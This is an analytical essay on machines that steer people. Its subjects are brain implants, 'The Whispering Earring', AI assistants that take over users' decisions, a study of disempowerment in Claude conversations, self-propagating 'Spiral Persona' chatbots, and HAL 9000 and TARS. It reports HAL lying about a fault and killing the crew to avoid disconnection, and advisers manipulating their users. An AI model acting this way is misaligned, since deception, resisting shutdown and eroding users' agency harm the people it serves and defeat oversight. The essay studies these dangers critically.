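*M3GAN 2.0* (2025) starts with a sales pitch much like the one Grey accepts. Gemma is the engineer who built the murderous robot doll of the first film. Her colleagues are showing an investor a robotic exoskeleton when it freezes with one of them, Cole, inside. The billionaire Alton Appleton then tells Gemma that any device relying on muscle signals will be slow and clumsy, and that she needs his neural chip. According to DMTalkies' *‘M3GAN 2.0’ Ending Explained & Summary*, Appleton couldn't walk until the chip let him stand. Gemma points out that his clinical trial put 30% of its subjects in hospital. She adds that an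 AI inside a human brain "is not gonna ride shotgun", according to the dialogue transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *M3GAN 2.0 (2025)*.

Gemma gets the chip anyway, from Christian, who hates AI and campaigns with her for regulation. He has secretly been using a killer android to frighten governments into banning the technology. When Gemma refuses to join him, his people strap her to a chair and implant the chip. He admits that this is a slight deviation from their ideology and promises her, "you'll still be you, just a version that I can deal with." He is describing a takeover that would be hidden from Gemma, because she would agree with him and think she always had.

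The film never shows whether this would have worked, because M3GAN has copied herself into the chip before losing her own body. She speaks to Gemma silently and can hear her thoughts, whereas STEM could not hear Grey's. When a guard comes to sedate them, M3GAN offers to "drive". Gemma says no, then gasps and says yes. M3GAN uses Gemma's body to deal with the guard. Gemma asks for control back, and M3GAN returns it after joking about how much Gemma seems to have enjoyed herself.

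GamesRadar+'s *M3GAN 2.0 ending explained* describes the later fight, in which M3GAN uses Gemma's body against a group of Christian's men. Near the end, M3GAN offers Gemma a turn, and she attacks one of the men so eagerly that M3GAN has to calm her down.

This scene replays the one in Serk's kitchen as comedy. Gemma agrees just as late as Grey did, under much the same pressure, and has no more power than he did to force out the AI inside her. The audience laughs because it has come to trust M3GAN, who has helped Gemma several times by this point. Gemma also has little standing to object on principle, because she had earlier put a chip in M3GAN's head to restrain her, and M3GAN has been demanding its removal.

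### Whether a person could be moved and still feel in charge

The simplest evidence counts against the films. Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon who operated on patients while they were awake, could make a hand move by touching an electrode to the motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he recalled that when he asked patients about these movements, they always said he had caused them, so they knew, like Grey, that the movements weren't their own.

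Delgado reported a stranger case in his book *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969). He stimulated a point deeper in a patient's brain, in the bundle of fibres called the internal capsule. The patient turned his head and slowly moved his body to one side, as though looking for something. Delgado repeated this six times over two days with similar results. The patient considered the movements his own, and each time Delgado asked what he was doing, he gave a sensible answer, such as that he was looking for his slippers or had heard a noise.

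This resembles RoboCop's implant with 1960s equipment, but Delgado said he couldn't tell whether the current had caused a movement that the patient then explained, or a hallucination that gave the patient a reason to look around. If it was a hallucination, the man's account would be roughly true, since he would have been searching for the source of a noise that wasn't there. The report also concerns a single patient, whose brain was presumably not healthy, and the same person pressed the button and asked the questions.

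Whether a patient believes he is making a stimulated movement himself can depend on where the current goes. Stimulation made another of Delgado's patients close his hand into a fist. When Delgado asked him to keep his fingers straight, he tried and failed, and remarked that the doctor's electricity must be stronger than his will. His movement was as involuntary as the other patient's search for his slippers, but he never thought he was doing it himself.

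Michel Desmurget and colleagues separated the wish to move from the movement itself in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, a study published in *Science* in 2009. They worked with seven patients who were awake during brain surgery, stimulating either the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, or the premotor cortex, which lies further forward and helps to prepare movements. They asked the patients what they felt and recorded the electrical activity of their muscles.

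Stimulating the lower part of the right parietal cortex gave patients a strong desire to move their left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same region on the left made them want to move their lips and talk. At higher currents, patients believed they had made these movements, although the recordings showed no muscle activity. When the premotor cortex was stimulated, patients' mouths and limbs visibly moved, but they firmly denied having moved.

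The researchers thus produced a wish and a false memory of acting without any action, and in other places an action that the person was unaware of. RoboCop's software has to produce both effects in the same person, for the same movement and at the right moment. The study didn't attempt this, but it makes the idea less absurd, because the feeling of having meant to do something evidently doesn't have to come from doing it. The review *Neuropsychology of the parietal lobe* similarly concludes from this line of research that people can be conscious of an intention to move independently of carrying out the movement.

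The result has limits besides the small number of patients, which was seven. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that half-second bursts of magnetic pulses produced a sensation of movement when applied over the motor cortex and a nearby premotor area, but not over the parietal cortex. The paper suggests several reasons why this differs from Desmurget's result. Desmurget's team stimulated for four seconds at a time, mostly at points further to the side, and asked about the intention to move rather than the sensation of moving. The paper also notes that one of Desmurget's patients had a tumour close to the stimulated area, which could have caused the surrounding brain to reorganise.

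The movements in these studies, such as a turned head or a closed fist, were much smaller than those in a fight scene, and nobody used them to carry out a plan. To move a person through a kitchen and make him kill someone, an implant would have to keep adjusting to what he sees and what his muscles are doing, and also give him intentions that match his movements.

### What implants do now

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or does both. The implants that have recently drawn the most attention only read signals. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, places fine electrode threads in the motor cortex, and its competitor Synchron places a mesh of electrodes in a blood vessel beside it. In both cases, software turns the signals into cursor movements so that people with paralysis can use a computer. In January 2026, Neuralink said that 21 people had enrolled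 in its trials. Because these implants send no signals to the brain, they can put the wrong word on a screen but cannot lift the user's arm.

Brain implants can now read more than Whannell let STEM read. Erin Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Cell*, decoded sentences that four people with paralysis imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. Because such a system might pick up thoughts its user wanted to keep private, they also tested a lock that opens only when the user thinks of an unusual phrase. It recognised the phrase more than 98% of the time. Like STEM's input guard, the lock checks that the user has given the signal but cannot check why.

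Devices that send signals are older and far more common. Deep brain stimulators deliver pulses through electrodes to calm the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease, and surgeons have implanted them in well over 100,000 people. Some newer implants also read brain activity. NeuroPace's implant for epilepsy, which American regulators approved in 2013, detects the start of a seizure and responds with a pulse, which is roughly what Crichton's surgeons attempted. In February 2025, the same regulators approved a Medtronic stimulator for Parkinson's that adjusts itself to the patient's brain activity. These systems act many times a day without the patient's approval each time, but they regulate a symptom within limits set by a doctor and don't control where the patient goes.

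The real device that comes closest to doing STEM's original job is a link between the brain and the spinal cord, which Henri Lorach and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023. Its user, Gert-Jan Oskam, had been paralysed for more than ten years after a cycling accident. Sensors over his motor cortex pick up his attempts to move, a computer decodes them, and a stimulator on his spinal cord activates his leg muscles. He can stand, walk and climb stairs. He had previously used a stimulator that ran without signals from his brain, and he told reporters that it had controlled him, whereas he controls the new one.

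His comment fits what Andrea Serino and colleagues found in 2022, when they studied a man with tetraplegia whose implant moved his hand by stimulating the muscles in his arm. They sometimes made the hand do what he intended and sometimes something else, and he felt more in control when the movement matched his intention. This is somewhat reassuring, because he could notice a mismatch, just as Grey does. But the result doesn't show whether he would notice an implant that changed his intention to fit the movement.

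The experiences of patients whose stimulators treat mood or compulsions come closer to that worry. Sanneke de Haan and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people who had received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and many said they felt more like themselves with the device on. In interviews by Eran Klein and colleagues (2016), some people with stimulators for depression or compulsions wondered how much of what they felt and thought was still theirs. Both reactions make sense, because a device that relieves a compulsion someone has always hated gives them back a choice. But it could also change what they enjoy, and they might have no reason to object.

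In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues published the case of a Dutch man whose stimulator for Parkinson's had made him manic. He became grandiose and chaotic and ran up serious debts. Medication didn't help, and turning the stimulator down ended the mania but left him bedridden. The stimulator wasn't steering him towards particular actions, and other people could see that something was wrong. But people in a manic state tend to feel fully in control, so he is probably a better real example of the films' premise than a patient whose hand twitches during an operation.

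His doctors had to find out whether he preferred the stimulator on or off, but the stimulation itself might determine his answer. They asked him while it was off, when they judged him able to decide. He chose to have it on, knowing he would have to live in a psychiatric hospital.

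## Machines that take over by giving good advice

The Dutch patient's doctors could turn off his stimulator before asking him what he wanted. Someone who has followed a machine's good advice for years can also stop listening to it, but he then has to decide with whatever judgement he has left, which may be badly out of practice.

An adviser can take control of a person without access to his nerves. If its advice is good, the person relies on it more and gets less practice at deciding, which gives him a better reason to rely on it next time, until the adviser is making the decisions. The adviser doesn't have to lie, and at the start the person can stop whenever he likes.

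### "The Whispering Earring"

The purest version of this plot is a very short story by the blogger Scott Alexander (2012), posted as *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. A small topaz earring whispers to whoever wears it, always beginning with "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it, and from then on it advises her on her decisions. Its advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself, though not always the best possible.

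The earring recommends whatever will make the wearer happiest, even if that means doing her job badly and spending the rest of the day in bed. It has no aims of its own. At first it advises her only on major decisions. As it gets to know her, it also tells her when to go to bed and what to eat for breakfast, which turns out to be exactly what she wanted. Finally it switches to its own language of hisses and clicks, each of which stands for a muscle movement, such as contracting the biceps by about a third. With practice she responds to these sounds as automatically as people jump at a loud noise.

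The earring's wearers usually end up rich and well loved, with large, happy families. In a book of 274 wearers' histories, no one regretted taking its advice, and everyone who disobeyed it regretted doing so.

A visiting sage, Kadmi Rachumion, investigates the earring. The priests who prepare the dead for burial eventually admit that in wearers' brains the neocortex, the outer part that does most of the reasoning and planning, has wasted away, while the parts that handle reflexes have swollen. Kadmi then puts the earring on and questions it for two hours, though Alexander never reveals what it told him. Afterward, Kadmi takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

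By the end, the earring directs its wearer's muscles as finely as STEM directs Grey's, but her own nerves carry out the commands. It also treats her much better than STEM treats Grey, because it doesn't cause the problems it solves and it warns her as soon as she puts it on.

Readers immediately disagreed about whether anything bad had happened to the wearer. One suggested that the wearer becomes a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. Alexander replied that he couldn't rule this out but didn't expect it. Another reader said she might not care who was living the pleasant life, as long as somebody was. Alexander asked her whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, took over her goals and then lived roughly her life, only better.

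The worm makes the loss vivid but the choice too easy. A third reader complained that the wasted brains do the same in the story, because nobody who knew about them would put the earring on. He proposed glasses that change how things look according to their consequences, so that salad tastes wonderful and a swindler looks like one. A knob adjusts the effect from 0 (ordinary sight) to 1. The wearer sets the knob and makes every choice himself, and each small turn makes good decisions a little easier. It is much harder to say which setting he should stop at, or whether he would still want to stop once he reached it.

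### Why readers apply a magic earring to AI

The story contains no machine, and Alexander wrote it ten years before ChatGPT came out. He has reportedly said he meant it as a parable about the danger of becoming too powerful oneself, and that it didn't work as one. One reader replied that ordinary people get that kind of power from technology, so a story about such power is almost bound to be about technology too.

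The earring still resembles an AI assistant. It talks in ordinary language, will discuss any subject, learns its wearer's tastes and becomes useful for smaller and smaller decisions. The essay *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* argues against the common reading of the story, which it describes as a warning against handing one's agency to an optimiser that seems benevolent. It mentions a recent post that applies the story to people who let Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, do their planning.

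The earring is never wrong, but every AI system sometimes is. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the essay, a reader argued that language models make worse decisions about a piece of writing than its author would if they took the time. He thought a better metaphor would be an earring whose advice is worse than your own judgement but saves you the trouble of thinking. People might well obey that earring too, because they were tired or in a hurry, and they would sometimes have reason to regret it.

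The same reader also distinguished the earring from the jewel in Egan's "Learning to Be Me". The jewel learns to make the decisions its owner would have made, while the earring makes better decisions in pursuit of the owner's goals. Someone who believes he would survive as a jewel could therefore still think the earring would replace him.

### The argument in steps

The case against the earring has three premises:

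1. Each piece of advice is better than what the wearer would have chosen.
2. It is reasonable to accept advice that is better than one's own choice.
3. A wearer who accepts all of it ends up choosing nothing.

If all three are true, a series of reasonable steps can lead a person to a condition that most people would refuse if offered it outright. Nobody else has taken over the person's choices either, at least not in the way STEM does, because the earring wants only the wearer's happiness.

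The weak point is the claim that accepting better advice is always reasonable. Taking the earring's advice about breakfast gives the wearer a better breakfast but slightly less practice at deciding. The loss of practice is too small to matter on any one morning, so it never seems a good reason to refuse. Over ten thousand mornings, these losses add up to an atrophied neocortex, much as the harm from individual cigarettes accumulates.

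The earring in Alexander's story is always right about what is better for its wearer, and its first advice is to take it off. Everything it recommends afterwards is good advice for someone who has already decided to keep wearing it. The wearer has therefore rejected the one suggestion about whether to follow the earring's advice at all. One of Alexander's early readers, who was willing to consider the earring if it helped her learn faster, said she couldn't see how anyone could accept everything but the first command.

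Another reader proposed wearing the earring for only a day or two a week, and taking it off for a month if it ever told him to do something for which he could see no plausible reason. This would probably stop the process before the hisses and clicks, since nobody could see the reason for an instruction to contract a biceps by a third. The rule works because he still decides for himself whether to go on listening. He might find it hard to keep, though, because on the days without the earring he would knowingly make worse choices.

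The claim that the wearer chooses nothing also needs qualifying. As one commenter pointed out, people already leave a good deal to processes they don't think of as themselves. They couldn't catch a ball if they had to work out each movement consciously, so it is normal not to control one's muscles in that sense. On Chin and colleagues' account of layered goals, the wearer could give up the details and still control the larger aim. But the earring has settled that aim for her, since it always works towards her happiness, and she no longer has the brain capacity to reconsider it.

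Some aims also cannot be handed over to an adviser. The same commenter observed that a person who wants to solve a Sudoku doesn't want to be told the answer. A good enough adviser would therefore keep quiet or give a hint.

### Doctors and maps

People already hand decisions to doctors, maps and accountants without losing control of their lives, and many are better off for it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Claude, discusses such cases. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, a sailor with GPS who forgets how to steer by the stars isn't disempowered, though he has lost a skill. Deference isn't a problem in itself either, since children defer to their parents and some adults choose to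 live under another person's authority.

They are more cautious about doctors. A doctor controls which drugs a patient can get and shapes how the patient understands his own illness, so harm is always possible. Medicine deals with this by training doctors in ethics and by making the patient's autonomy a central principle.

Maps and doctors are also more limited than the earring. A driver decides where to go before the map supplies a route. A patient can ask for a second opinion, and his doctor has no say in whom he marries. The objection therefore shows that relying on someone else's better judgement isn't bad in itself, but it is a much weaker defence of an adviser that covers everything, including what its user should want.

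The earring is hard to classify under Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment. They focus on what happens to people rather than on their capacities, and the wearer's life goes mostly very well. She acts in ways that suit her and doesn't regret them. They do count the loss of a skill as disempowering when a person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values, and someone with no working neocortex has presumably lost that. But nothing she said or did would reveal the loss, so researchers studying her conversations would probably conclude that she was healthy.

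### Advisers that work for someone else

The adviser in Ken Liu's story *The Perfect Match* (*Lightspeed*, 2012) belongs to a company, while the earring serves only its wearer. Sai, a paralegal, runs his life through Tilly, an AI assistant made by Centillion. She wakes him with music at the best moment in his sleep, tells him to have only a banana for breakfast and talks him out of making coffee because she has a coupon for a smoothie. She has also found him a date, Ellen, and expects him to be in love for at least six months.

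The date goes well but is slightly dull. During a lull, Tilly suggests in Sai's ear that he take Ellen for Japanese desserts, and he notices a craving for something sweet. He can't tell whether Tilly detected the craving or caused it. Octavius has the same difficulty with his mechanical arms in *Spider-Man 2*, but the stakes here are so low that most people wouldn't wonder. Sai wonders only because a neighbour, Jenny, asked him that morning whether he still knew what he wanted. He switches Tilly off, and Ellen goes home.

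The next morning Tilly is back, because Centillion has added an override for users who forget to turn her on again. When Sai joins Jenny's plot to corrupt the company's data, Centillion catches them. His phone was on her desk, switched off, but it had picked up the vibrations of her typing.

Centillion's founder, Christian Rinn, then makes the argument about doctors and maps aggressively. He asks Sai for his mother's phone number, and Sai has to resist reaching for his phone. Rinn concludes that people have already moved part of their minds into machines and that destroying Centillion would only let a worse company take its place. He also reveals that Jenny had moved in next door to use Sai, so a human friend had been steering him as well. In an *Author Spotlight* interview, Lightspeed asked Liu whether people should welcome or worry about algorithms that decide for them, and he said it depended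 on one's perspective.

Rinn's examples show that Sai depends on Tilly, but they don't show that she has to sell him things. She could look up facts such as phone numbers without recommending products such as the smoothie. At the end, Sai turns down the hot cider she offers, although it sounds perfect, and asks to wake up to "My Way". Tilly asks whether she should include the song in his future recommendations.

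In Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003), the system gives orders, and their quality hardly matters to the workers who follow them. A fast-food chain, Burger-G, commissions software called Manna to replace its restaurant managers. Manna tells workers through headsets what to do at every moment, including where to walk. Later versions call people in at short notice, fire them and compare their cleaning times with an industry average. Manna systems also share performance records, so a worker who loses one job has little chance of getting another. By then the software manages about half the workers in the United States, nearly all of them on the minimum wage.

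Manna's workers obey because they need the money. They keep their own goals and know they would rather be doing something else, so their position is very different from Sai's. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is about a slower loss of influence by whole societies. *Manna* adds to the other stories the idea that a company can start with help nobody objects to, such as a reminder that the bins are full, and build a system its workers can't afford to leave.

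In the novella's hopeful half, the narrator reaches a prosperous community in Australia, where surgeons replace three vertebrae in each resident's neck with a computer called Vertebrane and route the spinal cord through it. His guide, Linda, assures him that this is nothing like Manna because the user is always in control. She also says that robotic referees monitor everyone's senses, and that if someone runs at another person with a bat, a referee disconnects the attacker's brain from his muscles and takes over. Residents make the rules themselves. The narrator will spend almost a week learning about these rules, but he agrees to the operation the same day, mainly because he wants to try the games.

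In Ned Vizzini's novel *Be More Chill* (2004), a teenager named Jeremy swallows a pill-sized computer that talks to him inside his head and coaches him on how to be popular. Later, it takes control of his body. Advice also comes before control in "The Whispering Earring", but Jeremy's computer is inside him from the start and doesn't have to rely on habit to control his muscles.

The film *Control*, with James McAvoy, similarly follows a man whose brain implant gives him instructions. It adapts the podcast *Shipworm*, and filming began in Berlin in May 2024, but it doesn't appear to have come out yet. It is unclear from the published premise whether the instructions come from an AI or a person, so this may not be a story about AI control.

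### What people let Claude decide

Sharma and colleagues studied how often real conversations with an AI assistant carry this kind of risk by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used AI models to read the chats. One model discarded irrelevant ones, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a fairly lenient test on such a short scale.

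The researchers rated each conversation for three kinds of risk. *Reality distortion* means that Claude might leave the user with false beliefs, for example by agreeing that the government is following him. In *value judgement distortion*, the user lets Claude decide what is right or whether his partner is a good person. *Action distortion* is closest to the earring, because the user lets Claude make choices that depend on his own values, such as what to say to an ex.

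Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds each appeared in one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The paper estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion daily.

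Some of the behaviour the models summarised resembles Alexander's story. Users asked Claude for romantic messages, and Claude gave them the exact wording, including emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours. They sent the text and came back for the next one. The most dependent users asked whether they should shower or eat first.

The study found signs in 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Unlike the earring's wearers, these users regretted what they had done, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". They could still tell that the advice had been bad, or at least bad for them. In another 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and most of them kept those beliefs. The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement, but they could only have detected one if the user had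 returned to the same conversation to complain.

The study's biggest limitation is that it examined each conversation separately. If someone asked Claude one small question a day for a year and gradually stopped deciding anything, each conversation would look harmless. Within single conversations, people who handed over decisions mostly did so at a steady rate, though a substantial number handed over more as they went on. We can't infer much from this about what happens over months. The study also covers only Claude, and the researchers expect the rates to differ for other assistants.

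To study changes over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risk became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, but the researchers don't claim to know which.

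Users gave these risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs that someone had acted on the advice or adopted the judgement and regretted it. This is worrying if companies train their systems on such ratings, because users give their approval before they find out how the advice worked out. The researchers tested one scoring model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often replies were disempowering. So the test gives no evidence that training pushes Claude towards taking over people's decisions or holds it back from doing so. The researchers also acknowledge that people may simply like to defer.

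### "Parasitic" AI and its hosts

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes real chatbots in the language of the films. She read hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and found people who believed that a personality had woken up in their chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The cases multiplied from April 2025. Many of the personalities were obsessed with spirals, so she calls them Spiral Personas.

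Users tended to start by introducing the persona online and posting its manifestos, and by the summer some were letting it write nearly all their comments. Many also spread "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, or "spores", which store enough information to restore a particular persona. A persona can't post on Reddit by itself, so it depends on someone to copy and paste for it, much as STEM depended on Keen.

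Lopez compares the relationship to symbiosis and calls it parasitism when it harms the user, whom she calls the host. She stresses that a parasite needn't intend anything. She thinks most of the personas do harm, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but that many cases are benign. She says the effects range from preventing suicide to causing it.

Her evidence for the harm is thin. She had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She found the cases through public posts, so her sample leaves out people who talked to such a persona and lost interest. The posts also rarely include the earlier conversations, and one reader asked for complete histories to see how much the user had prompted the persona. Another called her claim that most cases were "clearly" parasitic deeply unsupported, and she now writes only that most seem parasitic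 to her.

Other readers objected to the comparison with parasites. One pointed out that hosts don't usually volunteer, whereas these users may think they are helping a fellow being in trouble, which would make them misguided altruists. Lopez replied that a host's consent and motives make no difference to whether the persona behaves like a parasite. That is fair as biology, but it makes the comparison depend entirely on harm, where her evidence is weakest. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, considers what the comparison would predict and accepts that it does not always hold.

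One commenter described going through something like this from April to late June, when they hardly ate, felt almost high the whole time and believed the AI was connected directly to their brain. Another reader replied that these were textbook symptoms of mania and urged them to see a psychologist. Tausk's patients had a similar belief about a machine with cranks and batteries, so we can't tell from the belief alone how much the chatbot contributed.

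## HAL 9000, the robots of Interstellar and control of the surroundings

In "The Perfect Match", Sai can turn down the cider that Tilly recommends, and nothing happens to him. People in a spacecraft or a sealed house have less freedom to refuse the machine that runs it, because it controls whether they can breathe, which rooms they can enter and whether anyone outside can hear them.

People notice little of this while the machine runs the ship as ordered, but a single refusal can cut them off from nearly everything they need.

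### What HAL does

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Stanley Kubrick wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, the spacecraft Discovery One is carrying five men to Jupiter. David Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and the other three are hibernating. The computer HAL 9000 runs the ship, keeps the sleepers alive, beats Poole at chess and tells a BBC interviewer that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake.

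HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission, which has involved some odd secrecy. Bowman guesses that HAL is preparing a psychological report on the crew. HAL confirms this, then breaks off to announce that a part in the antenna that links the ship to Earth will fail within 72 hours. Bowman goes outside in a small pod to fetch the part, and tests find nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and waiting for it to fail. Mission Control reports that, according to its own 9000 computer, HAL is mistaken, and HAL blames human error.

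Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to talk. They order HAL to rotate it, and when nothing happens they conclude that HAL cannot hear them. They agree to put the part back and, if it doesn't fail, to disconnect HAL's higher functions. They would have to leave its automatic systems running, which keep them alive. HAL watches through the pod's window and reads their lips.

Their test of HAL requires Poole to go outside again. While he is there, HAL turns Poole's pod on him, tearing his air hose and sending him spinning into space. Bowman takes a second pod to recover him and leaves his helmet behind. HAL then switches off the life support of the three hibernating crew members. Kubrick shows their deaths only through a display panel, where the warnings change until the last one reads "Life functions terminated".

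When Bowman returns with Poole's body and asks HAL to open the pod bay doors, HAL replies, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." It adds that the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it, and soon stops answering. Bowman can still steer the pod and his judgement is unaffected, but he has only the air he brought with him.

Bowman survives because the emergency airlock is the one door HAL doesn't control. He lets go of Poole's body, opens the airlock with the pod's mechanical arms, blows off the pod's door and crosses the gap without a helmet. Then he walks to the room that holds HAL's memory and pulls out the modules one at a time. HAL promises to do better, says it is afraid and finally sings "Daisy Bell".

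In *Intelligence artificielle / intelligence humaine*, the cognitive scientist Jacquemot (2025) writes that the film's essential question is whether the human or the machine should have the last word. Jacquemot later discusses self-driving cars, whose occupants can in theory take back the wheel but may not react fast enough in an emergency. Discovery has the same weakness. Its crew can enter the ship manually and disconnect the computer, but four of the five men die before anyone does either.

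An earlier draft of the story had a more innocent version of the locked door. The computer, then called Athena, refuses to let Bowman leave to retrieve the drifting antenna because "Directive 15" forbids leaving the ship unattended. Athena has no secret and isn't defending itself, but Bowman is just as stuck until he reprograms it, and meanwhile the antenna drifts further away.

### Why HAL does it

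Clarke's novel, also published in 1968, gives an explanation that the film leaves out. The authorities have found an alien object on the Moon and are sending the ship to investigate where its signal went. They have told HAL but not Bowman and Poole. HAL therefore has to give the crew accurate information while hiding the purpose of their journey.

In the novel, this conflict makes HAL neurotic. It begins to make mistakes that it would deny making. People on Earth monitor its work over a radio link, and HAL comes to experience that link as a conscience it can no longer obey. It falsely reports a fault in an attempt to break the link, though it wouldn't admit this even to itself. When HAL learns of the plan to disconnect it, it takes disconnection to be death, because it has never slept and doesn't know that one can wake up again. Later, when Bowman starts to revive the sleeping crew members,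 HAL opens the airlocks and lets the ship's air escape.

Clarke returned to the question in his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), in which HAL's creator, Dr. Chandra, restarts the computer. Chandra finds that HAL's orders to keep the secret contradicted its design, which was to process information "without distortion or concealment". With the crew dead, HAL would no longer have to lie to anyone. In the novel, the order is traced to Heywood Floyd, a senior space official, but in the film adaptation, *2010* (1984), Floyd is innocent and the White House is responsible.

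The explanation doesn't quite work logically. In the first film, a recorded message from Floyd that plays after Bowman has disconnected HAL shows that Mission Control meant to tell the crew everything when they reached Jupiter. HAL only had to keep the secret until then, so waiting would have ended the conflict without killing anyone. The version in Clarke's first novel is more convincing because it doesn't depend on HAL reasoning well. HAL is already unstable and panics when it hears that the crew may disconnect it.

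In the film of *2001*, nobody explains HAL's behavior. Two details fit Clarke's account. Floyd's message reveals that only HAL knew the secret on board, and HAL asks Bowman about his doubts just before it reports the fault. But the report could also be an honest mistake. HAL misstates a move in its chess game with Poole, and Kubrick, a keen chess player, may well have planted the error. Kubrick gave the critic Joseph Gelmis a different explanation from Clarke's, that HAL had an emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility. Jacquemot gives a third explanation, close to what HAL tells Bowman, that HAL removes the crew as an obstacle to the mission it was programmed to carry out.

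These accounts disagree about when HAL turns against the crew. If HAL's report of a faulty part is a mistake, HAL means no one any harm until it sees two men planning to disconnect it. But if the report is a trick to cut off contact with Earth, HAL is already acting against the crew while they fetch the part.

The sequel, the film *2010*, treats HAL fairly leniently. A second crew needs HAL to fire Discovery's engines so that they can escape, which means leaving HAL behind to be destroyed. They lie to HAL about the danger until Chandra tells it the truth, and it agrees to help. The humans still depend on engines that HAL controls, and the suspense comes from not knowing whether HAL will fire them once it understands that it will be destroyed.

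### Interstellar has no HAL

In Christopher Nolan's *Interstellar* (2014), no AI takes over the crew. The robots, TARS and CASE, serve the astronauts throughout, and the person who tries to seize the ship is a human scientist, Dr. Mann. The film borrows so much from *2001* that viewers can easily misremember it as another film about a dangerous computer on a spaceship.

As crops fail on Earth, Cooper, a former pilot, flies the spacecraft Endurance through a wormhole to look for a planet where people could live. Three scientists, including Amelia Brand and Romilly, and the two robots travel with him. TARS, a former Marine robot, is made of metal slabs that swing apart so that it can walk. *Strange Horizons* calls its body a clear homage to *2001*, and Dirks, in *Greatest Film Scenes and Moments*, hears something of HAL in its voice. In *Q&A*, an Associated Press interview, Lang (2014) asked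 Nolan whether the monolith in *2001* had inspired the robots' shape. Nolan said that the comparison was inevitable and that he didn't mind it. He also named the architect Mies van der Rohe as an influence.

The jokes also depend on HAL. At the launch, TARS asks whether everyone is all right and whether there are "plenty of slaves for my robot colony". It offers to flash a light when it is joking, then tells Cooper he can use the light to find his way back after TARS has blown him out of the airlock. A viewer who knows *2001* may spend the next hour expecting TARS to carry out these threats.

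Mann does most of what HAL did. Years before, he landed alone on an uninhabitable planet and sent back false data so that someone would come and rescue him. When the crew arrives, he takes Cooper for a walk, cracks his helmet and leaves him to suffocate. He has also rigged his own dismantled robot, KIPP, to explode, and the explosion kills Romilly. Then he steals a shuttle and sets off to take the Endurance. The novelization adds that he had turned against KIPP years earlier.

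Before the attack, Mann tells Cooper that a machine doesn't improvise well because nobody can program it to fear death. Nolan made nearly the same point to Lang, saying that human adaptability comes from a survival instinct, "which a robot can't have". Mind Matters (2024) reads Mann's speech as an excuse for what he had done. Fear of death also explains why TARS is safe and HAL, at least in Clarke's novel, is not. HAL kills partly because it believes it is about to die, while TARS has no such fear and agrees to drop into a black hole to collect data. Mann has the instinct that Nolan considers the human advantage, and it makes him the most dangerous person on the mission. Jacquemot asks whether the people who control real AI always mean well, and Mann is a clear example in the film of someone who doesn't.

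Both films also involve a lie about the mission. In *Interstellar*, Amelia's father, who runs the mission, has told everyone that he is close to solving an equation that would let people leave Earth. He has long known that he can't solve it with the information he has, and he expects only the frozen embryos aboard the Endurance to survive. The crew learns this from a video message from Earth. The fan-written site TV Tropes compares the scene to *2001* because CASE could have cut the damaging part but passes on the whole message. CASE has no orders to hide anything, so it isn't under the strain that HAL was. In *Interstellar* people keep the secret, and they cope with it better than HAL did, though Mann, who also knew it, may be an exception.

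### Ninety percent honest

TARS has adjustable settings for humor and honesty. Jonathan Nolan, who wrote the screenplay with his brother, told Lang that the robots' fictional designers wanted them to provide the companionship of a fellow Marine, and so gave them a sense of humor and "variable levels of honesty". Cooper finds the humor set at 100% and lowers it to 75%. He is more alarmed to find the honesty set at 90%. TARS explains that complete honesty isn't always the most diplomatic or the safest way to talk to emotional beings.

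The film never explains what TARS's 90% honesty setting means. TARS might tell an outright lie one time in ten, or it might only soften bad news. When Cooper asks whether Amelia is close to another scientist, TARS claims not to know, then mentions that it also has a discretion setting. This suggests tact more than deceit, but Cooper couldn't know from the number alone which he was getting. He can't rely on asking TARS either, since that answer might also be dishonest.

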